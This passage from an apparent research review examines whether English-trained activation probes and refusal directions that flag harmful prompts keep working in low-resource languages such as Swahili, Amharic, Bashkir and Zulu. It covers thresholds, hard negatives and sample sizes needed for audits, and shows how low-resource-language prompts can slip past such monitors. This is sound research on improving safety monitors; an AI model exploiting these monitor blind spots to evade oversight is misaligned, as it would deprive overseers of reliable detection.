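| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

In 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model, the prompts retain less than 10% of the English gap, and for literal prompts half of the values are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Swahili has negative values in Mistral and Qwen, so its result in one model can't be used to predict its result in another.

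Localization matters surprisingly little here, changing the retained component by no more than about three percentage points, while switching from English to any of the four languages reduces it by over 70. Oppong and colleagues also find that the literal and localized prompts are displaced from the harmless ones in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996, and conclude that the model understands them as similar. Part of this similarity comes from the calculation, because both displacements are measured from the same harmless average. If that average is far from both sets of harmful prompts, the two displacements will point in similar directions even when the prompts differ.

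The researchers think the models understand harmful requests in these languages but fail to connect them to refusal. The evidence for understanding is mixed. When asked in Swahili for a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral offered to find one, and the researchers cite this in the main text as a sign that it understood the request. But in an appendix note on the same example, they write that the model failed to understand the literal version and had a limited understanding of the localized one. Qwen answered Twi questions in French, apparently mistaking them for Wolof, and Mistral answered Amharic questions with strings that aren't Amharic words. A model that understands a language this poorly may have no clear representation of harm for a monitor to read.

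### When a small gap is enough

A small retained component sounds like bad news for a monitor, but how well a monitor ranks prompts depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(Δ / √(σ_H² + σ_N²))

where Δ is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores, σ_H and σ_N are the standard deviations of the two groups, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the English gap is 10 units and another language retains 9% of it, which is 0.9 units. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, the AUROC is Φ(0.9 / 0.71), or about 0.90. If the standard deviation is 2, the AUROC is only about 0.62. In English, the AUROC rounds to 1.000 in both cases, so a perfect English result can't tell an auditor which of the two situations applies.

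Even in the better case, the monitor would need a new threshold. A threshold halfway between the English groups is 5 units above the harmless average, and almost no harmful prompt in the other language would reach it. With the threshold moved to the midpoint of the smaller gap, the monitor would miss about 18% of harmful prompts and flag about 18% of harmless ones, which is poor for a safety monitor but still useful.

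This argument doesn't apply to the negative values, because when harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average, a smaller spread makes the ranking worse. For Swahili in Mistral, a retained component of −7.4% would change the gap from 10 units to −0.74, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 the AUROC would be about 0.15. If these values describe the models correctly, a monitor that uses the English difference of means would do worse than guessing in half of the pairs.

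A probe might still work there, because it needn't use the difference of means. Suppose only two of the numbers in an activation matter. In English, harmful prompts average 10 higher than harmless ones on the first number and 3 higher on the second. The first number varies widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. In Swahili, the differences are −1 and 3. The retained component is then

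100 × (10 × (−1) + 3 × 3) / (10² + 3²) ≈ −0.9

A logistic regression trained on English prompts would rely mostly on the second number, which separates the groups more cleanly and does so equally well in Swahili. The real figures for Qwen resemble this example. Swahili has a retained component of −1.1%, yet the English-only probe that Balani and Panda trained on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.991 in Swahili with easy negatives.

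Oppong and colleagues also trained English probes. On Mistral, these gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, despite the negative retained component. But the paper reports those probabilities only for harmful prompts. If harmless Swahili prompts scored just as high, the probe was detecting Swahili rather than harm.

However, the difference between probes and directions can't fully explain why the two sides disagree. Aziz and colleagues also used a difference of means, which ranked Swahili and Amharic prompts far better than chance on the same Qwen model, one layer earlier. Their direction pools ten languages, which may have helped.

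The choice of harmless prompts is probably more important. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless instructions into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a different source for almost every language: an English safety dataset, parallel English and Twi text, an Amharic instruction dataset, and Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, for Hausa and Swahili. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts in Hausa therefore includes any difference in topic, length or style between Do-Not-Answer and Aya. If the Aya prompts lie further towards the harmful end than the English harmless prompts, the retained component shrinks or turns negative, even in a model that represents harm identically in both languages.

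The paper's other figures give the ratio of the two displacements' lengths, because the retained component is their cosine similarity multiplied by that ratio, and the paper reports the cosine. For literal prompts, the displacement in the African languages is between 28% and 60% as long as the English one. So the harmful and harmless prompts are a fair distance apart in every pair, but mostly along directions other than the English one. These figures also leave open whether the models represent harm along those directions or the directions reflect differences between the datasets.

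Both sets of findings can therefore be correct. The English direction may capture little of the total difference between Oppong and colleagues' two groups of Hausa prompts but enough of the harm-related part to rank well-matched prompts. To test this, researchers would need to add harmless prompts with the same content to LoDNA's harmful prompts in every language, score both groups with one English-built monitor, and report the AUROC and the spread for each language. If the English monitor failed in a language, they could train a second monitor on that language. If the second monitor succeeded, the remedy would be training data in that language, but if it also failed, the model itself would need to improve.

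The test should also include a language in which safety works well, because nobody knows what retained component to expect in such a language. If it were 15% in German, for example, the figures for Twi would look much less alarming. Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable control language exists among open models of this size, since developers haven't aligned such models for safety in African languages. But the control could be a non-African language. Aziz and colleagues report that Qwen refuses 82.5% of harmful prompts in Arabic and 81.5% in Thai, so either language would be suitable.

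### Weaker clusters in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The study used the same harmless instructions in every language, which avoids mismatched datasets. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

The separation between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model follows roughly the same order. The silhouette score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik, 0.046 in Bashkir and 0.085 in Yoruba. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow (0.155 to 0.195 for Belarusian, for example), so the choice of prompts within the dataset doesn't explain the differences from English. Unlike the retained component, the silhouette score reflects how scattered the prompts are, so it is a better guide to whether a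 monitor would work.

The silhouette score still doesn't measure how well a monitor would rank prompts, because it compares distances across all the numbers in an activation, while a monitor can use only the few that matter. For example, if an activation has 100 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and two groups of prompts differ by 4 on just one of them, the silhouette score is about 0.04, close to the figure for Bashkir. Yet a monitor that reads that one number has an AUROC of 0.998. The scores do indicate a decline relative to English. If the scatter has a similar shape in both languages, the gap between the groups, relative to the scatter within them, is nearly four times as large in English as in Bashkir. An excellent monitor could still work after a decline that would make a mediocre one fail.

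In intervention tests, removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in all three languages, but directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect even in those two languages. This is a reason to start a Bashkir monitor from the English direction rather than a new one, provided that the monitor reads the right layer.

The best layer for a monitor may differ between languages. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Belarusian direction is close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction is nearly orthogonal to it. Bashkir's direction is most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. Builders usually choose the layer using English prompts, so they could place the monitor where the signal is strong in English but nearly undetectable in Bashkir. Correcting this requires labelled prompts in the target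 language, though perhaps not many, since the builder only has to choose among a few dozen layers. The same shift could explain some of the low retained components in the four African languages, which Oppong and colleagues' table reports only for layer 16.

Belarusian's results may be better partly because it is closely related to Russian and uses nearly the same alphabet, so the model can reuse what it learned from Russian text. Tajik is just as close to Persian, but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Persian uses Arabic ones, so the model may not recognize the words they share. Three languages and one model are too few to confirm this explanation. If it is right, however, a language's resource tier is a poor predictor of whether an English monitor will work, and an auditor would do better to check which larger languages it resembles in written form.

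Poor translation could also produce low scores, because garbled prompts are hard to tell apart. Ivanova checked the machine-translated prompts using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers. The check was weakest for Bashkir and easier for Tajik, but Tajik scored nearly as low, so bad translation is unlikely to be the only cause. The harmless prompts were easy negatives, yet the model still separated the two groups only slightly in Bashkir and Tajik.

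## Whether the test includes harmless requests that sound harmful

Both sides accept that an English probe can distinguish harmful Swahili prompts from everyday Swahili instructions, but they disagree about what this proves. Balani and Panda argue that a probe can do this without detecting harm, and that English probes do much worse in low-resource languages when the harmless prompts sound harmful.

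### What a probe can read instead of harm

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training prompts. Many studies take the harmful group from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct instructions to do something dangerous, and the harmless group from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark therefore has an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer deleted the punctuation before fitting anything. Balani and Panda don't mention doing this, and the full stop remains when a prompt is translated into Swahili.

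Length is another cue. In Balani and Panda's easy test, ranking the prompts by token count gives an AUROC of 0.688. Vocabulary is a stronger cue. In *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), two classifiers trained only on word and character counts scored 0.976 and 0.987 on a broad test of harmful against harmless prompts, but only 0.535 and 0.567 when both groups covered the same topics. Probes that read a model's activations can behave similarly. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), most of the probes flagged a harmless discussion of game strategy because of its alarming words.

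The earlier algebra needs one more term to describe this:

h = m_ℓ + t·v + c·u + e

Here c measures how alarming the wording sounds, and u is the direction along which the model represents c. With easy negatives, harmful prompts have higher t and c than harmless ones, so a probe can use both. With hard negatives, harmful and harmless prompts have about the same c, so only t helps distinguish them.

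Suppose that in English the harm term and the wording term each add 3 units to the gap between the average scores, and that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 1.000 with easy negatives and 0.983 with hard ones. Suppose also that another language keeps the whole wording gap but only a tenth of the harm gap, perhaps because the model processes the word for "bomb" correctly but not the request as a whole. The AUROC in that language falls to 0.584 with hard negatives but only to 0.990 with easy ones, so an auditor who tested only easy negatives would see a loss of 0.01.

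### English probes in nine other languages

Balani and Panda took their hard negatives from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite built to identify models that refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions with alarming words in them, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ as little as possible, such as how to "kill a person". The safe questions cover ten types, including figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. The alarming words can mislead models as well as probes. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions.

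The easy test consists of 200 AdvBench prompts and 250 Alpaca prompts, and the hard test uses XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions. Length barely distinguishes unsafe from safe questions in the hard test, with an AUROC of 0.534. Balani and Panda trained a separate English probe for each test, translated all the prompts into nine languages with a small version of NLLB-200, and scored the translations. The table gives the AUROC for both models.

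| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
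| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, the average drop from the easy test to the hard test is 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. On Aya, the corresponding drops are 0.002, 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic on Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may be doing no better than guessing. The interval for Telugu is wide, from 0.666 to 0.899, but all of it is below the scores of the high-resource languages.

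AUROC makes the decline look more abrupt than it is, because it has little room to move near 1. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between the averages, in standard deviations, is

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the hard test on Qwen, d is about 3.9 in English, 2.5 in Mandarin, 2.1 in Hindi, 1.1 in Swahili and 0.2 in Amharic. Hindi loses nearly half of the English separation, though its AUROC is only 0.066 lower. The problem therefore starts well above the low-resource tier, and Balani and Panda's description of transfer to high-resource languages as "largely stable" is generous to Mandarin.

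### Translation quality and tokenization

Bad translations could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda used NLLB-200 to translate the hard prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals. They used chrF, which measures how much two texts overlap in their sequences of characters and gives identical texts a score of 100. Languages with lower chrF had larger drops (a correlation of −0.751 on Qwen). The correlation depends heavily on Amharic, which has the lowest chrF, at 55.5. Without Amharic, it is −0.459 and no longer significant, but eight languages are too few to conclude that translation quality doesn't matter.

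Comparing languages with similar chrF is more informative. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, yet on Qwen their AUROC drops by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. Swahili and Mandarin, a pair the paper doesn't discuss, both score about 62, but their drops are 0.204 and 0.035.

Unfortunately, back-translation can miss exactly the errors that matter most in XSTest. One safe question asks where to buy a can of coke. If the translator picks the word for the drug, the harmless prompt becomes a harmful one with the wrong label, but the return trip may restore "coke" and leave chrF high. Of the 250 safe questions, 50 are homonyms or figures of speech. If a translator made all 50 indistinguishable from harmful prompts, and the other 200 kept the English AUROC, the total would be

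0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

Broken wordplay could explain much of the drop in Swahili and Telugu. Translation damage could explain Amharic's 0.561 only if it extends well beyond these two types of question, which is possible given Amharic's low chrF.

The other possible explanation is tokenization. Fertility is the number of tokens a tokenizer uses for each word of the English original. Qwen's tokenizer uses 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu. Reassembling words from so many fragments might weaken the signal that reaches the last token. Fertility correlates with the drop at 0.592 on Qwen and 0.720 on Aya, though only the Aya correlation is statistically significant.

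To separate these influences, Balani and Panda computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after accounting for others. With chrF held fixed, resource tier still correlates with the drop, at 0.695 on Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 on Aya (p = 0.032). With fertility also held fixed, the correlations fall to 0.280 (p = 0.465) and 0.419 (p = 0.261), and neither is significant. Fertility's correlation with the drop isn't significant either when tier and chrF are held fixed. Comparisons between individual languages are also inconclusive. Hindi has slightly higher fertility than Amharic on Qwen but only a sixth of its drop, and Telugu has by far the highest fertility but half of Amharic's drop.

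Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations, partly because the explanations overlap. Tokenizers split text in low-resource languages into small pieces because they were built with little such text. If scarcity causes this fragmentation and fragmentation weakens the signal, holding fertility fixed hides the effect of scarcity. The cause matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, but less to an auditor, because the English score was a bad guide to the Amharic one whatever the reason. However, the study gives the auditor no dependable way to predict the score in a tenth language from its tier.

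### What else changed between the two tests

The harmful prompts changed from AdvBench to XSTest between Balani and Panda's two conditions, although they write that the conditions share a fixed pool of harmful prompts and differ only in how wording relates to meaning. They also describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as "safe requests" that resemble unsafe ones, and then label them harmful. According to Röttger and colleagues, the contrasts are unsafe. The count of 200 matches the unsafe set, so the mistake is probably in the paper's wording and not in the labels.

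The test may be hard because the harmful prompts changed. XSTest's safe questions are easy to tell from AdvBench prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models and found an average AUROC of 0.998 for AdvBench against XSTest's safe questions, slightly higher than the 0.992 for AdvBench against Alpaca. Schwarz found 0.996 to 0.999 for the same combination in five larger models, whose monitors flagged at most 1.2% of the safe questions. AdvBench prompts are commands and XSTest prompts are questions, which gives a probe an obvious cue. The safe questions are hard negatives only when the harmful prompts are their own unsafe counterparts.

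If Balani and Panda had replaced only the harmless prompts, the English score might hardly have changed, and the effect in Amharic is unknown. The measured drop also includes the effect of anything that makes XSTest's unsafe questions harder to recognize than AdvBench's commands. Many of those questions are unsafe because of a single word, which a translator can easily lose.

The two tests also used different layers, because Balani and Panda chose the layer with the best English score separately for each. On Qwen this was layer 13 for the easy test and 23 for the hard one, and on Aya it was 3 and 20. They suggest that the hard test's best layer is later because a real concept of harm takes more computation than a surface cue, which is plausible. But if Qwen, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares fewer features across languages in its last layers, reading layer 23 of 28 would lower scores in every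 language but English, whichever negatives the test used. They computed activations at every layer, so they could check this by reporting both tests' scores at each one.

A less visible problem is that the test prompts in every language other than English are translations of the prompts used to train the probe. With 450 prompts and thousands of weights, a probe can partly memorize individual prompts. If the model represents a French translation almost as it represents the English original, the probe will tend to give the right answer even if it has learned nothing general about harm. The model probably represents Amharic translations less like their originals, so memorization would help less in Amharic. Some of the gap between French and Amharic could therefore reflect how closely the model aligns translations rather than how well it represents harm.

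The English score avoids this because it comes from held-out prompts, but the random split left other questions of the same type in the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a stricter split that held out each type of XSTest question together with its unsafe counterparts. Probes trained on four instruction-tuned models then scored between 0.899 and 0.951, compared with Balani and Panda's 0.997. The two studies also used different models and read activations differently, so the split may not explain the whole gap. Still, 0.997 looks too high for an English probe tested on new types of harmless requests that sound harmful. If the true figure is nearer 0.93, such requests also affect the English probe, and the contrast with other languages is smaller than the table suggests.

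The study also covers only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Balani and Panda compressed both to 4 bits per weight to fit them on one small processor and didn't run the uncompressed versions, so they can't rule out that compression harms the weaker languages most.

### Matched requests in English

Schwarz's main experiment tests the same idea in English without changing the layer. It fits a difference of means to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, sets a threshold that should catch about 95% of harmful prompts, and applies both unchanged to pairs of requests on the same topic. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analyzing it. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one. On the 70 pairs of the main set, the AUROC was between 0.701 and 0.860, depending on the model. (Balani and Panda quote a range of 0.590 to 0.690, which doesn't match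 these results and may come from an earlier version.)

The harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores overlapped across pairs, so no single threshold worked well. The original thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Logistic regression and two other kinds of classifier, trained on the same easy prompts and used at their own thresholds, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A monitor built using harmless prompts that are easy to recognize can therefore fail in English too, and a new threshold may not fix it.

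However, the models' activations did contain the distinction. In the three models that Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on some of the pairs scored 0.980 to 0.995 on the others. Some of this success may come from patterns in how a language model worded the pairs, since classifiers that saw only the words reached about 0.955 after the same training. A direction fitted to about 3,000 other requests, with an adjustment for how the activations scatter, provides stronger evidence because it scored 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any pairs.

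Balani and Panda found that a particular probe trained on English, at a particular layer, stops distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. This doesn't by itself show that the representation of harmfulness degrades, as they conclude. They didn't train a probe on XSTest questions in Amharic, which could succeed at that layer or another.

Balani and Panda also cite Llorente-Saguer for the claim that hard negatives expose weak monitors, but the result they cite is for ShieldGemma, a language model that classifies text. ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 against all the harmless prompts together, but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst results were on XSTest. Llorente-Saguer's own directions, which use activations, did not have this problem with XSTest, for the reason given above.

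A probe trained on one set of hard negatives can still wrongly flag others. Tsatsos tested probes trained on XSTest on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests written to sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests, compared with at most 3% of Alpaca instructions. The probes had learned something about harm, since they beat a classifier that saw only the text, but on one model their AUROC was only 0.03 higher.

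### What could settle the disagreement

Defenders of the optimistic view still have several replies. Aziz and colleagues accept that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts can weaken in some settings. Adding their direction to the activations also makes models refuse, which would be unlikely if the direction tracked only punctuation. This shows that the direction contains something relevant to safety, but not that this part produces the high AUROC. On Qwen, they read a middle layer, close to Balani and Panda's easy layer and far from the hard one. No one has tested Gemma, the model with the best results in low-resource languages, on the XSTest questions in those languages.

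If the scores on hard negatives (harmless requests that sound harmful) are right, a new threshold can't fully solve the problem. Assuming the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79, as in Swahili and Telugu, means that a threshold halfway between the groups misses about 29% of harmful prompts and flags about 29% of harmless ones. For Amharic, both figures are about 46%. Most traffic doesn't consist of hard negatives, though, so a monitor that responds to wording may still be useful. It would distinguish a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe, and its mistakes would mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous things.

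Researchers could help settle this disagreement too by adding two kinds of harmless prompts to LoDNA's harmful ones. For the first kind, native speakers would match each harmful prompt with a harmless request that uses the same alarming words. They would draw on ambiguities in their own language, since English puns seldom survive translation. The second kind would be ordinary instructions with the same form and about the same length. One English probe per layer, trained on prompts that have no counterpart in the test, would score all three sets.

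They could then measure the separation d directly from the scores, which avoids the ceiling of AUROC, and compute for each language

R_ℓ = d_ℓ(matched negatives) / d_ℓ(ordinary negatives)

In the invented example above, R is 3/6, or 0.5, in English and 0.3/3.3, or about 0.09, in the other language. If the optimistic view is right, R in Amharic should be close to R in English, even if all the scores have shifted. If Balani and Panda are right, R should be much lower in Amharic at every layer. A probe trained on other matched Amharic prompts would then show whether the model lacks the distinction or represents it in a different direction from the one the English probe measures.

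## What an English test result certifies: thresholds, averages and sample sizes

A monitor's English test result could be badly misleading about other languages even if the monitor ranks prompts as well in every language as it does in English, including when the harmless ones sound harmful. This is because whether it raises an alarm depends on a threshold as well as the ranking.

### A shift that AUROC can't show

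Let a monitor's scores on English prompts follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and on 3 for harmful ones. The AUROC is then

Φ(3 / √2) ≈ 0.983

The builder is willing to flag 1% of harmless prompts and therefore puts the threshold at 2.326, the point that 1% of a standard bell curve exceeds. The miss rate is then

Φ(2.326 − 3) = Φ(−0.674) ≈ 0.25

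In a second language, both averages are 1 lower, so harmless prompts centre on −1 and harmful ones on 2. The gap is still 3 and the AUROC still 0.983, but at the same threshold the miss rate rises to Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.04%.

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, threshold 2.326 | 25% | 1% |
| Second language, threshold 2.326 | 63% | 0.04% |
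| Second language, threshold 1.326 | 25% | 1% |

A monitor that fails in this way appears to work well. If 100,000 messages arrive in each language and 100 in each language are harmful, the monitor raises about 1,074 alarms in English, of which 75 are justified, and only 81 in the second language, of which 37 are justified. Staff who review the alarms would find that 46% are justified in the second language and only 7% in English, and might conclude that the monitor works better in the second language. Hardly any users of that language would complain about wrongful blocks, and the 63 harmful messages that the monitor missed would not appear in the alarm log. If both averages were instead higher by 1, the problem would be much easier to notice, because the monitor would flag about 9% of harmless messages.

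The repair in the last row of the table needs no labelled data. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the builder can collect messages in the second language and move the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. This works only if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts have shifted by the same amount. If only the harmful prompts score lower, by 1, the miss rate is again 63%, but the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, so the builder can't detect the problem from the harmless messages. The AUROC would then fall to 0.921, and no threshold could restore both of the English error rates.

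The size of the shift is invented, but harmful prompts in low-resource languages did score lower in the tests by Aziz and colleagues.

### How well thresholds travel

A threshold can fail without any change of language. Tsatsos set thresholds at which the four probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At the same thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which are also in English, because those prompts scored lower. If the scores in both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the average fell by 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, about twice the shift in the example above. Part of the drop may have come from overfitting, since the probes were trained on the XSTest prompts.

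Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after the model is updated. He trained each probe on a base model, before any chat training, and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest and by at most 0.053 on OR-Bench, where it usually improved. But the share of OR-Bench's harmless requests that the probes wrongly flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the reasoning models. A developer who checked only the AUROC after such an update would miss this increase.

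Rotation alone could have a similar effect on misses. If two round clouds of activations turn by 30° relative to a probe, the gap between their average scores shrinks to 87% (cos 30°) of its original size. In the worked example, the gap would fall from 3 to 2.6. This would lower the AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.967, but if the harmless scores stayed where they were, the miss rate would rise from 25% to 39%. Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the reasoning models, somewhat more than this calculation predicts.

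The choice of harmless prompts for calibration also matters. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' messages, a linear probe flagged between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the collection of messages. Much of the probe's apparent protection had come from flagging too many messages. New thresholds based on real messages brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but they also lowered the probe's average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack, from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

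One of the twelve attacks uses prompts in Zulu. On Llama-2, a detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts had an AUROC of 0.902 for the Zulu attacks, but it caught only 3.4% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless messages. If the scores for harmless and attack prompts formed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 57%, so the worked example can overstate how many attacks a real monitor catches. The researchers tested four internal detectors on four models, and in 8 of the 16 combinations the AUROC for Zulu was at least 0.85 while the detection rate was below 20%.

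The closest evidence on probes applied to a language they weren't trained on comes from mathematics. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes to predict from a problem's last token whether a model would solve it. An English-trained probe on Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.729 across nine other languages, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. But its predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 points for the same-language probes. Applying one correction to all the languages reduced the error only to 9.9 points, which is consistent with the scores having shifted by different amounts in different languages. Some of the error probably came from differences in the model's success rate between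 languages, which wouldn't affect a harm monitor. The model solved 72% of the problems in English but only 15% in Swahili, so training on English would have biased the probe towards predicting success.

Evidence from more languages comes from decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of several options. Software typically acts on an answer if its probability exceeds a threshold. This poses the same statistical problem as an internal monitor, although the threshold applies to the model's output. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for each of 25 such models so that 95% of accepted answers in English were right. With the same thresholds, 90.6% of accepted answers were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, because the models' accuracy had fallen about twice as much as their confidence.

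Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested a decision model called Jev and found that a threshold calibrated in English for 95% accuracy met that target in only 8 of 51 other language varieties. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, a margin of 1.2 points. The target held in every variety where Jev lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy and failed wherever the loss was larger. Jev's probabilities were still close to its actual accuracy everywhere, with average errors between 0.9 and 3.0 points. A developer could therefore show that a model is well calibrated in every language even though its threshold fails in most of them.

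A shared threshold can also be too strict. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), one threshold let a model handle 59% of English requests without human help, but only 36% of Swahili and 27% of Javanese ones. Keeping errors within 5% required thresholds ranging from 0.44 to 0.94, depending on the language.

In at least one clear counterexample, from speech, a threshold set in one language worked in others. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) describes a detector that decides when a speaker has finished. When its threshold was set for 5% false alarms in one language, its false-alarm rate in the target language was between 3.5% and 6.5% for all 20 pairings of source and target languages. Recognizing the end of a sentence may transfer across languages more easily than recognizing harm. A threshold may therefore work in a new language,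 but confirming that requires a test in that language.

### What an average over languages hides

An auditor may try to solve the problem by adding some prompts in other languages to the English test and reporting one figure. In the worked example, if 95% of the harmful prompts are English and 5% are in the second language, the pooled detection rate is

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.73

compared with 0.75 for English alone. A difference of two points looks like noise, although the monitor misses nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts in the second language. Even if it caught none of them, the pooled rate would still be 71%. The pooled false-alarm rate is actually slightly better than the English one, at 0.95%.

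*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) includes a general formula for this effect. With D for the pooled detection rate, D_ℓ for the rate in language ℓ, D_other for the rate in all other languages together, and π for the language's share of the harmful cases, it becomes

D_ℓ = D − (1 − π)(D_other − D_ℓ)

In the example, the formula, which is a rearranged average, gives 73.1 − 0.95 × (75.0 − 37.2), or about 37%. The difference in brackets can't exceed the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores, which is 38 points for bell curves one standard deviation apart. For such curves, the detection rate in the second language can therefore be at most 36 points below the pooled rate, whatever the threshold. Here it is 35.9 points below, so the example's threshold is almost the worst possible for this shift.

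The smaller a language's share of the cases, the less the average miss rate limits how high that language's own miss rate could be. If a monitor misses 1% of all harmful cases, it could miss up to 20% of those in a language that makes up 5% of the cases, and all of those in a language that makes up 1%. To rule out a miss rate above 5% in the latter language from the pooled rate alone, the pooled rate would have to be 0.05% or lower.

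Statisticians have studied the same problem in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that an average guarantee can hold despite systematic failure in one subgroup if better results in another make up for it. A guarantee for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. But *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that calibrating separately on examples from each group can provide guarantees for groups named in advance. The results become unstable when a group has few examples, as is usual for low-resource languages.

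An auditor who doesn't know which groups to name can instead use the method in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), which estimates the smallest subpopulation size at which a model's worst-case performance is still acceptable. The method's guarantee weakens as the subpopulation shrinks, so it would be of little use for speakers of a language that makes up one message in a thousand.

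None of these methods can make up for the missing data in an English-only test. Their guarantees require calibration data that resemble the data in use, and an English-only test has no data from the second language, not even a small group. With π equal to zero, the pooled figure is the English figure, which is compatible with any miss rate in Amharic.

### How many harmful examples a claim needs

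To make a claim about one language, an auditor needs enough harmful examples in that language. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is p and the auditor tests n harmful prompts, chosen independently. The monitor catches each one with probability 1 − p, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor sees no misses and wants to claim that p is below a limit p₀, the risk is that p is really p₀ or higher and the monitor was lucky. The chance of such luck is at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

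(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

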